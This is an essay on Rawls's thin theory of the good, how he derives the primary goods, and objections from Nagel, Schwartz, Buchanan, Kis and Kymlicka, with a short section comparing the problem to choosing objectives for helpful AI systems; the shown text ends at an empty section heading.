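# Rawls's thin theory of the good, its critics, and what the debate predicts for AI objectives

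## What Rawls needed a theory of the good for

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) developed the thin theory of the good, an account of what is good for people, as part of a theory of justice. It relies only on what a rational person would want and on general facts about human life. It contains no principle of justice and does not rank ways of life. Rawls used it to support a short list of "primary goods": rights and liberties, opportunities, powers of office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He presumed that every rational person wants these things, whatever else she wants. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, his 1971 book revived the social-contract tradition, in which philosophers test institutions by asking what free people would agree to. Critics soon replied that the list already favours some ways of life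 over others.

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) starts from the fact that people who live together and cooperate do better than each would alone. They therefore share an interest in keeping the arrangement going, but they also care how the gains are divided, because each prefers a larger share for pursuing her own ends. So they need principles for choosing among possible constitutions, property systems and economies. Rawls calls the conditions that create this need the circumstances of justice, and credits the account to David Hume. The material conditions are that many people occupy one territory, nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest, and resources are moderately scarce. The other conditions concern the people themselves, who have different plans of life and imperfect judgment, and who come to hold different religious, philosophical and political beliefs.

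Disputes about justice can arise even among unselfish people. The ideals of saints and heroes can conflict as hopelessly as any other interests, and Rawls thinks these conflicts are the most tragic of all. A community of saints devoted to one clearly defined religious end would have no disputes about justice, since its members could settle every question by asking what served that end. Actual societies share no such end. A devout believer and an atheist cannot decide how to run the schools by asking which arrangement best promotes a good life, because they disagree about what a good life is.

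Utilitarians count every satisfied desire as good, whatever the desire is for, and favor the institutions that produce the most total or average satisfaction. Rawls objected that this standard can justify worse lives for some people if others gain more. He also objected to counting every desire. If some citizens enjoy discriminating against others, a utilitarian must weigh that enjoyment and can recommend suppressing it only because other arrangements would produce more satisfaction.

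### The original position

Rawls proposed to look instead for the principles that free and rational people would accept if they chose them together, once and for all, as equals. He calls this imagined choice the original position and the choosers the parties. He uses taxes to show why the parties must not know their own circumstances. A man who knows he is rich may find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, and Rawls expects a man who knows he is poor to propose the opposite. So the parties decide behind a "veil of ignorance". No party knows her class, her talents, her attitude to risk, her generation or how rich her society is. Nor does she know her conception of the good, meaning her view of what makes a life worth living and the aims and loyalties that go with it.

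The parties still understand economics, politics and psychology, and they know that the circumstances of justice hold. Since they all have the same information, they all find the same arguments convincing, and nobody can hold out for better terms because nobody knows which terms would favour her. Rawls can therefore treat the agreement as the choice of one person picked at random. He also makes the parties "mutually disinterested", meaning that each tries to do as well as possible by her own aims, with neither envy nor benevolence towards the others. He does not claim that real people are like this. Since each party might turn out to be anyone, she has to consider everyone's interests, so disinterest and ignorance together are meant to serve the same purpose as good will.

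The agreement is hypothetical, and Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, objected that hypothetical agreements bind nobody. The reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, is that Rawls meant the device to help people work out what follows from convictions about fairness they already hold, not to create new obligations. Rawls also tests the original position against our considered judgments. We are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, so if some description of the original position led to principles that allowed them, we would have reason to change the description. He calls the state in which principles and considered judgments match "reflective equilibrium".

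On this reply, the original position only draws out the consequences of conditions we accept, so a critic who finds one of those conditions biased can reject the result. One of the conditions is the parties' idea of what is good for them.

### Two principles and their order

The parties choose from a menu that includes versions of utilitarianism. Rawls argues that they would begin with equal shares, since nobody in their situation can expect more than an equal share and nobody has reason to settle for less. Then they would ask whether some inequality could leave everyone better off. Suppose higher pay draws people into difficult work, and the extra output raises every income. People without envy have no reason to refuse. But because they start from equality, those who stand to gain least have something like a veto, and the better-off must be able to justify their advantage to them. The result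 is two principles, which in slightly simplified form are:

- Each person has an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone else can have as well.
- Social and economic inequalities must (a) work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, within the limits of fair saving for later generations, and (b) attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

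Part (a) is the difference principle. Suppose income stands in for all the primary goods, and there are two groups of equal size. An equal division gives each group 100, a second arrangement gives them 120 and 200, and a third gives them 110 and 400. The difference principle selects the second, although the third has a much larger total.

The basic liberties are the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, freedom of conscience and thought, freedom of the person, the right to hold personal property, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. They do not include a right to own factories. Rawls puts these liberties first, fair opportunity second and the difference principle third. He calls this a lexical order because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Citizens therefore may not trade away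 basic political rights for economic gains, even if they are willing to and the gains are large.

Rawls conceded that this ranking looks extreme at first sight and is at best an approximation. In a preface dated 1990, he added that the case for the difference principle is less evident than the case for equal liberties and fair opportunity, and is unlikely ever to be as evident. So an objection to one part of his theory, such as its treatment of income and wealth, need not weaken another, such as his argument for liberty of conscience.

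### The right before the good

The principles also limit what people may count as good. The parties accept equal liberty before they know their own aims, so they agree to keep whatever aims they turn out to have within its bounds. A man who discovers that he enjoys seeing others less free than himself has no claim to that enjoyment. A utilitarian would weigh his pleasure and might find it outweighed, but Rawls gives it no weight because an interest that requires injustice has no value. This is what Rawls means by the priority of the right over the good, under which people may form and pursue their own conceptions of the good within the limits set by principles of justice.

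The theory still needs some idea of the good. To choose principles, the parties have to prefer some outcomes to others, but the veil has removed every ordinary ground for preference. A party cannot favour religious freedom because she is devout, or high wages because she wants a large house. Rawls himself asks how the parties can tell which principles are to their advantage if they do not know their aims, and whether they are simply guessing.

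Rawls stipulates that the parties "normally prefer more primary social goods rather than less". Whatever a party's aims turn out to be, she can expect liberty, opportunity and means to be useful for them. He admits that some people may find they do not want more, for religious or other reasons, and replies that nobody will force them to take it. How he arrives at the list of primary goods and whether that reply is good enough became separate disputes.

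Rawls's argument depends heavily on his stipulation that the parties want primary goods, as a comparison with the economist John Harsanyi shows. Harsanyi also imagined a rational person choosing a society without knowing who in it she would be, but he concluded that she would maximise average well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the different results chiefly to the fact that Rawls says what his parties want, whereas Harsanyi gives his no definite motivation, which leaves his answer "somewhat mysterious". Without the desire for primary goods, Rawls's parties would have no particular reason to prefer his two principles either.

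Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel, two critics whom philosophers call communitarian, thought the stipulation could not fill the gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they objected that nobody can choose ethical principles rationally without knowing her main purposes in life or the values of her community. The usual answer is that a person can know much about the conditions she needs without knowing what she needs them for, since nearly any life goes better with personal security and without social chaos. Rawls adds that a choice is rational if the chooser reasons well from the information she has, however little.

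This answer seems right, and it shows that people can have reasons for a choice even when they don't know their ends. But security is an easier case than a larger income, so the answer leaves open whether everything on Rawls's list belongs there.

Rawls needed a theory of the good mainly to give the parties a motive, but he also needed it to identify the least advantaged, the group the difference principle refers to. He identifies them by comparing people's shares of primary goods, without considering how happy they are or how well they are living. The parties want these same goods when they choose principles, and citizens later use them to determine who has least.

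### Thin, full and thick

Rawls calls the account of the good that serves these purposes the thin theory, and describes it as "restricted to the bare essentials". The full theory takes the principles of justice as already established and uses them to explain further kinds of goodness. We can call someone a good assassin without approving of anything he does, because we mean only that he has the skills a person who hires assassins would want. Explaining that judgment requires no principle of justice. But a good judge has to be impartial and want to decide cases fairly, and we need principles of right to say what that involves. We also need them to say what makes a good person. Rawls warns that anyone who mixes the two theories will argue in a circle, using the principles of justice to supply the premises that were supposed to support them.

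Rawls keeps the distinction between the thin and full theories even where the full theory is available. Late in the book he asks whether having a sense of justice is good for the person who has it, and he insists on using "good" in the thin sense. The full sense would make the question too easy to answer, because the principles of justice would already be part of the standard.

Avoiding circularity is one reason for keeping the theory thin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that complete accounts of the human good are deeply controversial, and that attributing one to the parties would ignore the disagreement that made the original position necessary. Rawls shares this concern, and wants to describe the original position using only weak and widely accepted assumptions. But an account of the good can avoid circularity and still be controversial. The view that pleasure is the only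 good, for example, uses no principle of justice, but a great many people reject it. A theory that is thin in Rawls's technical sense may therefore still take sides between ways of life, and many of his critics have pressed him on this point.

The word "thin" has caused confusion. Communitarian writers often oppose it to "thick", and apply both words to the conceptions of the good that people live by. A monk whose faith and order shape his whole day might have a thick conception in this sense. Weithman (2015), in *Thin and full theories of good*, points out that Rawls draws a different distinction. Rawls opposes "thin" to "full", and both words describe theories of what makes something good, not anyone's way of life. So the thin theory does not imply that citizens have, or ought to have, thin lives. The monk can accept it as an account of what the parties may assume, and go on living as he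 did. He may still object that the list built on it suits other people better than it suits him, but he needs an argument for that beyond the word "thin".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "thick" and "thin" in a third sense, to describe how much the veil of ignorance itself hides. In utilitarian versions the veil is thin, because the impartial chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances and is ignorant only of which person she is. Rawls's veil is thick because it also hides what any particular person desires. The thicker the veil, the more the parties depend on a general account of what is good for them.

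### The same hope in the design of AI

Designers of AI systems face a related problem. One way to make a capable system safe is to give it boundary constraints, which forbid it to intrude on what belongs to a person, such as her body, property or decisions. A system can obey all of these rules by doing nothing. An assistant that never touches a patient's money, medicine or choices without her permission wrongs nobody, but it may not help her either.

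Designers who want a system to help people, as well as be restrained, therefore add an objective of doing good, and then they need some account of what is good for the people concerned. Those people disagree about it, and often the system will not know what a given person wants. This makes it tempting to keep the objective thin and have the system provide what is useful for almost any aim, for example by widening people's options. Rawls's worry about circularity has no obvious counterpart here, because nobody is using the objective to derive principles of justice. His other reason for thinness, the wish not to take sides between ways of life, applies directly, and critics ask whether designers who rely on it are repeating his hope of neutrality and will meet the same objections.

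## How the thin theory arrives at the primary goods

Rawls stipulates that the parties want primary goods. To avoid making this arbitrary, he bases it on a general account of goodness, which he calls "goodness as rationality". On this account, a thing is good when it has the properties it is rational to want in a thing of its kind. He claims little originality for the idea, and Aristotle, Kant and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick all held something similar. He thinks utilitarians and contract theorists can agree on it, which suits his aim of starting from weak premises.

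### From a good watch to a good life

The definition has three stages:

1. A is a good X if it has, to a higher degree than the average X, the properties that it is rational to want in an X, given what people use X's for.
2. A is a good X for a particular person if its properties are the ones she would be rational to look for, in view of what she can do, how she is placed and what she plans to do with her life.
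3. The third stage repeats the second and adds that her plan, or the relevant part of it, must itself be rational.

A good watch keeps accurate time and is not too heavy. Makers and buyers can share this standard because most people want a watch for much the same purposes. When a buyer's purposes differ, the general standard is little help, and she has to ask whether the watch is good for her. A diver, for example, may do well to choose a heavy one. The third stage matters when the purpose itself is flawed. A man might plan to paddle to an island he believes is an hour away. A small canoe may suit that plan and so be good for him at the second stage. If the island is really a week away, the canoe is not good for him at the third stage, because he would drop the plan if he knew the distance.

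So the definition depends on what makes a plan rational. Rawls borrows from the American philosopher Josiah Royce the idea that a person is a human life lived according to a plan. A plan, in this sense, is a loose hierarchy of aims that is less detailed about distant years than about next week. For example, we know we will want to eat in ten years, but we leave the choice of meal until then. Even someone who decides to let things come as they may has a plan, though it may not be a rational one.

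A rational plan must first respect certain principles of rational choice:

- **Effective means:** achieve an aim at the least cost, or achieve as much of it as the available means allow.
- **Inclusiveness:** choose the plan that achieves everything its rival would achieve and something more. If a traveller can do in Paris all that she wanted to do in Rome, and other things besides, she should go to Paris.
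- **Greater likelihood:** if two plans serve roughly the same aims, choose the one that gives some of them a better chance and none a worse one.

Rawls calls these "counting principles" because a person can apply them by counting her aims and estimating her chances, without asking how much she wants each thing. They settle few real choices. If Paris has one painting the traveller longs to see and Rome has another, counting does not help her choose.

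Inclusiveness is also less obvious for a whole life than for a holiday, because over a lifetime people can choose which desires to develop. A woman who is content with her garden may say that she loses nothing by never acquiring a taste for opera. Rawls has two answers. The first assumes that happiness depends partly on the proportion of our aims that we achieve. If the gardener achieves six of her ten aims, then adds and achieves another, her proportion rises from 60 per cent to about 64. This answer seems weak, since any easy aim, such as walking to the gate each morning, would raise it just as much. The second answer is that people in fact want wider and more complex pursuits. It depends on a psychological claim, the Aristotelian Principle.

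When the counting principles leave more than one plan, the rational plan is the one the person would choose with "deliberative rationality", an idea Rawls adapts from Sidgwick. She would choose this way if she accurately foresaw the consequences of each plan, fully imagined what it would be like to live it, and made no mistakes in reasoning. The plan she would then choose determines her real good. She can still be blameless if she follows a worse plan, provided she did the best she could with the information she had.

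The test lets us criticise desires as well as means. A mathematician trying to prove that π is an algebraic number would give up this aim if he knew it was impossible. Some aversions date from childhood accidents and fade once we see where they came from. It is also irrational for a person to care less about her own future merely because it is in the future. But deliberation takes time and effort, so Rawls accepts that it can be rational to stop at a satisfactory plan, and that a lucky person may live by impulse exactly as she would have chosen on reflection.

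### The Aristotelian Principle and the man who counts grass

We can use all this to test a plan, but not to work out what the plan contains. Rawls himself calls the definition "purely formal". To identify which ends people are likely to have, he adds general facts about human needs, abilities and dependence on one another, along with a principle of motivation.

The Aristotelian Principle holds that, other things equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities grow or the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. Rawls pictures activities in chains, where each step uses all the skills of the step before and some new ones. People tend to climb whichever chains they are on until the burden of further training outweighs its rewards, or the training takes time from something they like better.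 This is why most of us don't try to perfect how we tie our shoelaces, although a prisoner with little else to do might. The principle does not favour any particular chain. Its companion effect is that we enjoy watching other people's skill and come to want it for ourselves.

Rawls anticipates the complaint that this has "the ring of a philosopher's principle with little to support it". He points to the play of children and animals, and to the way religious practices, games and crafts grow more intricate over time. He also thinks natural selection would have favoured creatures with such a tendency. These observations make the principle plausible, but they are casual evidence for a psychological law. Rawls also allows that fear, risk and other inclinations can override the tendency, so a person who prefers easy pastimes does not refute the principle.

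Rawls therefore makes sure that his definition of a person's good does not depend on the Aristotelian Principle. He imagines a man whose only pleasure is to count the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. We would look for an explanation, perhaps that he has a neurotic fear of company and counts grass to avoid people. But if he really enjoys this and nothing else, and nobody can change him, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him and that a rational plan for him will centre on it.

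Goodness as rationality does not rank lives by their achievements, so almost any activity could be at the centre of somebody's good. Under an account that did rank them this way, the man would be wasting his gifts. If the parties knew only the definition of goodness as rationality, they would have no idea what to ask for.

### From one plan to every plan

A magnifying glass is good for the grass counter and a violin is good for a violinist, but a primary good has to be good for both of them. Even if every plan needs some means, it doesn't follow that some means serve every plan. Each way of life might need its own tools, with none useful to all of them.

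Rawls derives the primary goods partly from the structure of rational plans. Since nobody knows in detail what she will want in twenty years, a rational planner postpones the decisions she can and secures general means for later use. A student who has not chosen a profession has reason to keep her savings and her freedom to move, and a party behind the veil of ignorance is in an extreme version of her position. Rawls also argues that the principles of effective means and inclusiveness together make it rational, other things equal, to prefer greater means and wider interests.

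The rest of the argument is supposed to come from general facts. Rawls allows himself to use facts about human wants and abilities, the stages of growth and the care they require, and people's need for one another, along with the Aristotelian Principle. To avoid circularity, he leaves out every principle of justice. He then says that the claims of these goods "seem evident enough" and takes the list as established, without deriving each item.

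Even Rawls's grass counter needs the liberty to stand in a public park without the police removing him. He also needs an opportunity to sell his mathematical work, and some income so that he can spend less time working and more time counting grass. A preacher or a cook could use the same goods for different ends.

The list begins with natural primary goods, such as health, vigour, intelligence and imagination. Social institutions affect these but do not directly control who has them. Rawls builds his principles on the social primary goods, which he groups broadly as rights, liberties and opportunities, and income and wealth. He adds self-respect later. In *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, the political philosopher Kis (2002) uses the 1971 edition, where the list also includes powers. The revised edition drops the word from the main list but still counts the rights and prerogatives of authority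 among the goods that people hold unequally.

Rawls still has to show that more of the primary goods is always better, because the parties are to prefer principles that would give them more. He says that a rational plan must allow for these goods because no plan can succeed without them. This shows that everybody needs some of them, but it doesn't follow that more is always better, just as everybody needs some salt but can have too much.

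### The two conditions behind the list

Kis sets out what the argument requires under the name of the "assumption of neutrality". It has two parts. No plan that a person might turn out to have can conflict with wanting more of the primary goods, and none can conflict with the way the theory orders them. To put this in symbols, let P be the set of permissible plans. Let x and y be bundles of primary goods, with xᵢ the amount of good i in bundle x, and let V(p, x) stand for how well plan p goes with bundle x. The conditions are:

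(1) For every plan p in P and all bundles x and y, if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every good i, then V(p, x) ≥ V(p, y).

(2) For all plans p and q in P and all bundles x and y: V(p, x) ≥ V(p, y) if and only if V(q, x) ≥ V(q, y).

Condition (1) means that having more of any of the goods never makes a plan go worse. Condition (2) means that mixtures of the goods rank in the same order under every plan. While Rawls is drawing up the list of primary goods, "permissible" can only mean rational, because he cannot yet use justice to remove awkward plans from P.

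Suppose there are two goods, liberty and income, and three people with different plans. The scores show how well each plan would go under each of four bundles of these goods. Comparisons between scores are meaningful only within a row.

| Plan | A: liberty 1, income 1 | B: liberty 3, income 1 | C: liberty 1, income 3 | D: liberty 3, income 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 4 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
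| Shopkeeper | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Hermit | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

The journalist and the shopkeeper both satisfy condition (1), since adding either good raises their scores. If these were the only possible plans, a party who did not know which was hers could safely choose D over the other options, and B or C over A. But she could not choose between B and C, because the journalist prefers B and the shopkeeper prefers C. Condition (2) therefore fails, even though everyone wants more of both goods.

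The hermit also violates condition (1), because with liberty fixed at 1, raising his income from 1 to 3 lowers his score from 2 to 0. If he could refuse the extra income without penalty, C would be as good for him as A and the condition would hold. This is in effect Rawls's reply. Critics dispute whether refusal is always so easy.

According to Kis, the two failures have different consequences. If the ranking of the mixtures depends on a person's plan, the parties have no common standard for choosing and the outcome is indeterminate. If some plans give no reason to want the goods on the list, the list favours a special class of plans, and a procedure that distributes these goods is not neutral. He thinks this leaves Rawls with a dilemma. Parties who stay behind the veil and know that primary goods are not neutral cannot tell when seeking more would benefit them. If they learn their aims,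 they can tell, but they start to bargain, and the result depends on who has more bargaining power.

The dilemma seems too strong as an argument about rational choice. People buy insurance without knowing that they will need it, and a party who knew that primary goods help with nearly every plan would have good reason to seek them. Rawls claims only that the parties "normally" prefer more. Neutrality is harder to defend this way. If the goods suit 95 plans out of 100, choosing them may be a sensible gamble for someone who does not know her plan, but people with the other five plans can still complain that the list was not made for them.

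One way to escape condition (2) is to replace the list with a single good. Kis considers legal theorist Bruce Ackerman's "manna", an imaginary resource that can turn into any object a person desires. With one good, there are no mixtures to rank. But parties who wanted only as much manna as possible would give up freedom of speech whenever doing so got them more manna, so Rawls would lose the priority of liberty. He therefore needs several distinct goods and must say how to compare them. His ranking of liberty above income partly solves that problem.

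### Why self-respect is on the list

Rawls says that self-respect is "perhaps the most important primary good". He defines it as a person's conviction that her plan of life is worth carrying out and her confidence that she can carry it out. Money and freedom are of little use to someone who has lost either, because she will not use them to pursue aims that she thinks are worthless or expects to fail at. Self-respect therefore passes the test of being useful for any plan. Rawls thinks the parties would avoid "at almost any cost" social conditions that undermine it, and he counts his two principles' support for self-respect as a strong reason for adopting them.

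In Rawls's account, a person's sense that her plan is worthwhile depends on two conditions. The plan should be rational, and in particular should call on her abilities in the way the Aristotelian Principle describes. She should also find that people she respects and whose company she enjoys appreciate what she does. Rawls says that people need not be gifted artists or scientists to meet these conditions, because the level of achievement does not matter. A weak chess player needs a club where the others find his games interesting. For most people one such group is enough, as long as citizens do not rank each other's ways of life when they settle questions of justice.

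Strictly speaking, the social bases of self-respect belong on the list of primary goods, because no government can distribute self-respect itself. Kis finds two such bases in Rawls: the public recognition that every citizen has the same basic rights, and the freedom to form associations with people who share one's interests.

The grass counter fits badly here. The usual supports of self-respect depend on the Aristotelian Principle, but his good does not. He counts alone, at a task that hardly grows more complex, and he may have no group of peers to admire his totals. He may not need one, but then the argument for these particular supports rests on how most people are rather than on the definition of good.

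### Facts about people and judgments of value

Several premises in the derivation are factual. People need food and care, they depend on others, and money can buy many different things. The Aristotelian Principle and the claim that people lose heart when nobody values what they do are also factual, and a psychologist could try to test both.

Other premises are evaluative, even though they contain no principle of justice. Defining a person's good as what she would choose with full information rejects the view that some lives are better whatever people would choose. The standards of rational planning also include some value judgments. Rawls says that a person should give equal weight to every part of her life, and that expectations that rise over the years are generally better than ones that fall. Many readers will agree, but no survey of what people want could show that they ought to plan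 this way.

The two kinds of premise are easy to confuse in the case of self-respect. Kis imagines a critic who holds that a sense of worth should come from belonging to a community with inherited traditions, not from clubs that people join and leave at will. Evidence that club members feel more secure would not answer her, because she is asking what people may properly base their self-respect on. Kis concludes that this part of the argument is ethical rather than psychological. He seems right, so people could agree on every fact about human needs and still disagree about what belongs on the list of primary goods.

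In the 1990 preface, Rawls called the account of primary goods one of the serious weaknesses of the first edition. He wrote that it left unclear whether a good counts as primary because of natural facts about human psychology alone, or also because of a moral ideal of the person. He chose the second view and redefined primary goods as what free and equal citizens need, given their interest in developing and exercising their two moral powers.

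## Does everyone have reason to want more of them?

In 1973, two years after the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, two critics argued that not every rational person has reason to want more of the primary goods. Both had in mind people whose good depends on how a whole society lives.

Thomas Nagel argued in *Rawls on Justice* that the idea of primary goods favours individualistic ways of life. Money, opportunities and liberties are useful to a person with aims of her own, such as building a career or learning the violin. They are less useful to someone whose good consists in certain relations between people, such as owning things in common, because she cannot create those relations by herself, however large her share of primary goods. Nagel thought that parties who choose principles to secure these goods may therefore commit themselves to a society that violates their deepest convictions,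 and discover this only when the veil of ignorance lifts.

In *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973), Adina Schwartz used the example of a socialist. The philosopher Adrian Piper summarises Schwartz's argument in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of her book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*. If the parties prefer more wealth to less, they will choose principles that help to produce a society built on that preference. One of them may then discover that she is a socialist who finds such a society unacceptable.

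Suppose someone thinks that people should work because others need what they make, without calculating what each task pays. Higher wages then draw people into difficult jobs, which raises output and everyone's income. Her neighbours also begin to ask what each task is worth to them. She is richer, but she objects because the kind of work she valued has gone, not because her share is too small.

Piper points out that Nagel, Schwartz and several other early critics share an assumption, which she calls the continuity thesis. They picture the parties as adults who choose principles, remember doing so, and later live in the society they have chosen, where they may regret the choice. Rawls instead describes the parties as "theoretically defined individuals" whose motives he stipulates, so nobody leaves the original position and discovers that she is a socialist. But the objection doesn't depend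 on the continuity thesis. An actual socialist can ask why the agreement should matter to her. Part of Rawls's answer is that the parties want only what she too has reason to want, and she can reply that she has no such reason.

### Why refusing a larger share may not help

When Rawls replies that nobody has to accept a larger share, he treats the extra as an option that a person can decline.

That may satisfy the hermit, but it does not answer the socialist, because the parties are choosing principles for a whole society, and different principles produce different societies. How well a person's plan goes depends on both her bundle of goods and the society she lives in. If bundle y contains more than bundle x, Rawls's reply shows that being offered y instead of x does no harm within the same society s. But the parties have to compare x in society s with y in another society, t. Someone who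 ends up in t can give back the difference between y and x, but she will still be living in t rather than s.

Suppose the members of a village farm their land together and each has an income of 100. If they divided the land and sold their crops separately, each would have 130. A woman who values the common work could give away the extra 30, but she would still live in a village of separate farms.

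Liberties can work the same way. A shopkeeper who wants her town to rest one day a week gains nothing from a right to open on that day. She can keep her own shop shut, but the streets will still be busy if her competitors open theirs.

A defender of Rawls can answer that his principles don't require the village to divide its land, and that its members may farm together as long as they like. Much depends on property law. If each member may withdraw her share and sell it, the common farm lasts only while nobody does. If several people have claims on every field and none of them can sell it alone, the farm is more secure, but a member who would rather farm separately cannot. The law has to choose between these rules before anyone decides how to live.

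Kis compares two social orders that both respect basic rights. In the individualist order, most property is private, strangers trade in markets, and people join and leave associations as they like. In the communalist order, people have overlapping claims on the same resources, owe relatives and neighbours help that nobody has specified in advance, and belong to the communities they were born into. Kis thinks anyone who accepts Rawls's list of primary goods will prefer the individualist order, because markets are more likely to raise incomes and Rawls expects people to find much of their self-respect in groups they have freely joined.

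A communalist will object that the comparison is unfair because it measures the two orders by goods that one of them supplies better. Kis examines three replies to this objection.

### People who might change their minds

In *Revisability and Rational Choice*, Buchanan (1975) tried to show that the primary goods are useful even to people whose present aims do not require them. He argued that people can be wrong about what is good, just as scientists can hold false theories, and that it is therefore rational to keep one's conception of the good open to revision and to give rival conceptions a fair hearing.

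She then has reason to want the conditions in which she would notice a mistake, and the means to live differently if she found one. Buchanan's example of such a condition is freedom of speech, and his example of such means is wealth, because people can use it for almost anything. If this is right, the socialist should want more wealth too, because she might later change her mind about socialism.

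The English philosopher John Stuart Mill had defended liberty in a similar way, as something people need in order to find out by experiment what makes them happy. Buchanan's argument is more abstract. It does not assume that a person's good is her happiness, or that her aims concern only herself, so it is meant to apply to a missionary or a revolutionary as much as to someone choosing a career. He cites a passage from Rawls's essay "Fairness to Goodness", which was unpublished at the time and appeared in *The Philosophical Review* in October 1975. Rawls includes a related idea in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, where the parties think of themselves as free persons who "can revise and alter their final ends" and who put the liberty to do so first. Sandel and the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor pressed a separate dispute over whether people can stand back from their ends in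 this way.

Kis accepts that people should admit they might be wrong, but objects that the veil of ignorance goes well beyond this. To hold a belief is to think it true, and a person who gives the beliefs she rejects the same standing as her own no longer really holds hers. He adds that people examine their lives and revise their views from a standpoint they already have. A Catholic and a Marxist may both be open to criticism, but they will not find the same criticisms serious.

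This seems to prove less than Kis wants. A woman can be sure that her house won't burn down this year and still insure it. Similarly, she can be committed to her religion and keep some savings in case she leaves it, without thinking she is as likely to leave as to stay. If she can keep her options open without giving up much, Buchanan's argument gives her a reason to do it.

Kis gives the example of an ascetic for whom saving money would be a serious sacrifice. The ascetic believes that, with so much misery in the world, the only life worth living is to work very hard and give away everything beyond bare subsistence. He admits that he may become a hedonist when he is old. Buchanan's argument implies that he should save something for the hedonist's pleasures, but any money he saves is money he does not give to somebody who needs it now. Kis says that the ascetic would regret and be ashamed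 of his possible conversion, and would see no reason to save for it. Saving would go against his present convictions, so he could not describe it as a neutral precaution.

Kis seems right about this, and the case defeats Buchanan's argument as a claim about every rational person. But it is not a counterexample to Rawls's claim. The ascetic rejects Buchanan's reason for wanting a larger income, but he has another good reason to want one, since he could give more away. The list therefore serves him well, even though he keeps almost nothing for himself.

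Kis takes a harder case for Buchanan from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects that by then he will be a conservative and want to keep it. So he signs a document that gives the land away, and arranges that only his wife can release him from it. Like Buchanan's rational person, the nobleman foresees that his aims may change, but he concludes that his later self should have fewer means and less freedom to use them.

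Kis's other main case concerns liberty. His "old conservative" thinks that a way of life deserves respect only if it belongs to an existing tradition, and that too much public questioning can destroy a tradition and leave people with no shared standards. He admits that he might be mistaken and wants somebody to be able to examine his beliefs. But he would leave this to a few wise people who are discreet about their doubts, an idea Kis associates with the political philosopher Leo Strauss, and he would censor the general public. So he can agree with Buchanan that beliefs need testing and still not want as much freedom of speech as possible.

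Keeping quiet himself would not help the old conservative, because the liberty is an equal liberty for everyone and he worries about how other people will use it. Rawls cannot yet reply that a man who wants to censor his neighbours has no complaint. Many readers will feel that this is so, and his finished theory supports it, but the reply relies on principles of justice, which Rawls cannot use while he is still deriving the list of primary goods. At that stage the old conservative is a person with a coherent plan who does not want more of one of the goods.

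### The cost of an unpopular way of life

In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), the Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes three versions of the charge that liberal states favour individualistic lives, and argues that each misreads liberal theory. He also says the critics raise important questions about the relation between state, society and culture, which liberals have neglected as much as their opponents have.

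Kis takes up one of Kymlicka's arguments. Kymlicka accepts that, under Rawls's theory, the cost of a way of life depends on how many other people share it. A socialist cannot start a socialist community alone, and if few people want to join her, she will have trouble finding the land and money for one. But whether others join depends on how they judge her way of life against the alternatives. If she fails to persuade them, she is in much the same position as a cellist who wants to play string quartets in a town where nobody else plays. Her plan is expensive because of other people's choices, not because of the list of primary goods.

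The argument is convincing up to a point, since nobody has a right to have other people join her way of life. But the communalist may reply that people decline to join her because they already live in an individualist society, with its property law and labour market. If they had grown up in a communalist society, they might have declined to join the individualists.

Kis thinks Kymlicka needs a further premise to answer this reply, and he supplies one. Suppose that free choices would lead to markets and private property whichever order came first, perhaps because trade with strangers is more efficient than exchange among relatives. Then it would not matter that the individualists started with an advantage. A communalist society would have become individualist anyway, without force, so people might as well start with an individualist order and avoid the transition.

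But Kis rejects this premise too, because it implies that people compared the two orders and chose markets. He sets aside the fraud and violence that accompanied the historical spread of markets, since both of his imagined societies enforce basic rights. Even so, he describes two ways a system of mutual gifts could disappear without anyone deciding to end it.

In the first case, people go on giving as before, but spend some of their leisure earning money to buy things that their neighbours do not make. They value these things more than the lost leisure, and everyone still receives the same gifts, so at this point some people are better off and nobody is worse off. Higher incomes then cause the population to grow. The gift system cannot support the larger population and gradually breaks down, until only the market can keep everyone alive.

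In the second, people who have a good year sell part of their surplus instead of giving it away. Each thinks of this as an exception and expects others to still be giving when her own bad year comes. But too many people make the same exception, so those who have a bad year must borrow. Their debts leave them with no surplus to give away later, and before long no one can rely on gifts.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second process is so hard to stop. Suppose help from the others is worth 5 to each household, and a household gains an extra 2 by selling its surplus. The table shows what one household gets, depending on what it and everyone else do.

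| This household | The others keep giving | The others sell |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps giving | 5 | 0 |
| Sells | 7 | 2 |

Whatever the others do, the household does better by 2 if it sells. Every household is in the same position, so they all sell without being forced to, and each ends up with 2. Each would rather have kept the gift system and received 5.

These are models, and Kis does not document a village where either happened. Some people must have left such villages gladly, tired of their relatives' claims on them. But Kymlicka's argument, as Kis completes it, relies on inferring what free people prefer from what they end up with, and the models are enough to show that this inference can fail.

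Kis has another reason to distrust the inference. When someone in a market society declines to join a commune, she is turning down a commune surrounded by markets. Its members may have narrower opportunities than they would if everyone lived communally. So her refusal doesn't show whether she would prefer a wholly communalist society to her own.

A communalist could therefore ask for constitutional limits on the sale of property, to protect people from their own temptation to rely on the gift system while withdrawing from it. Kis thinks communalism is mistaken, but he argues that its opponents cannot refute it by predicting that markets would win, since communalists already expect this and want the limits for that reason.

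### Comparing the people who do worst

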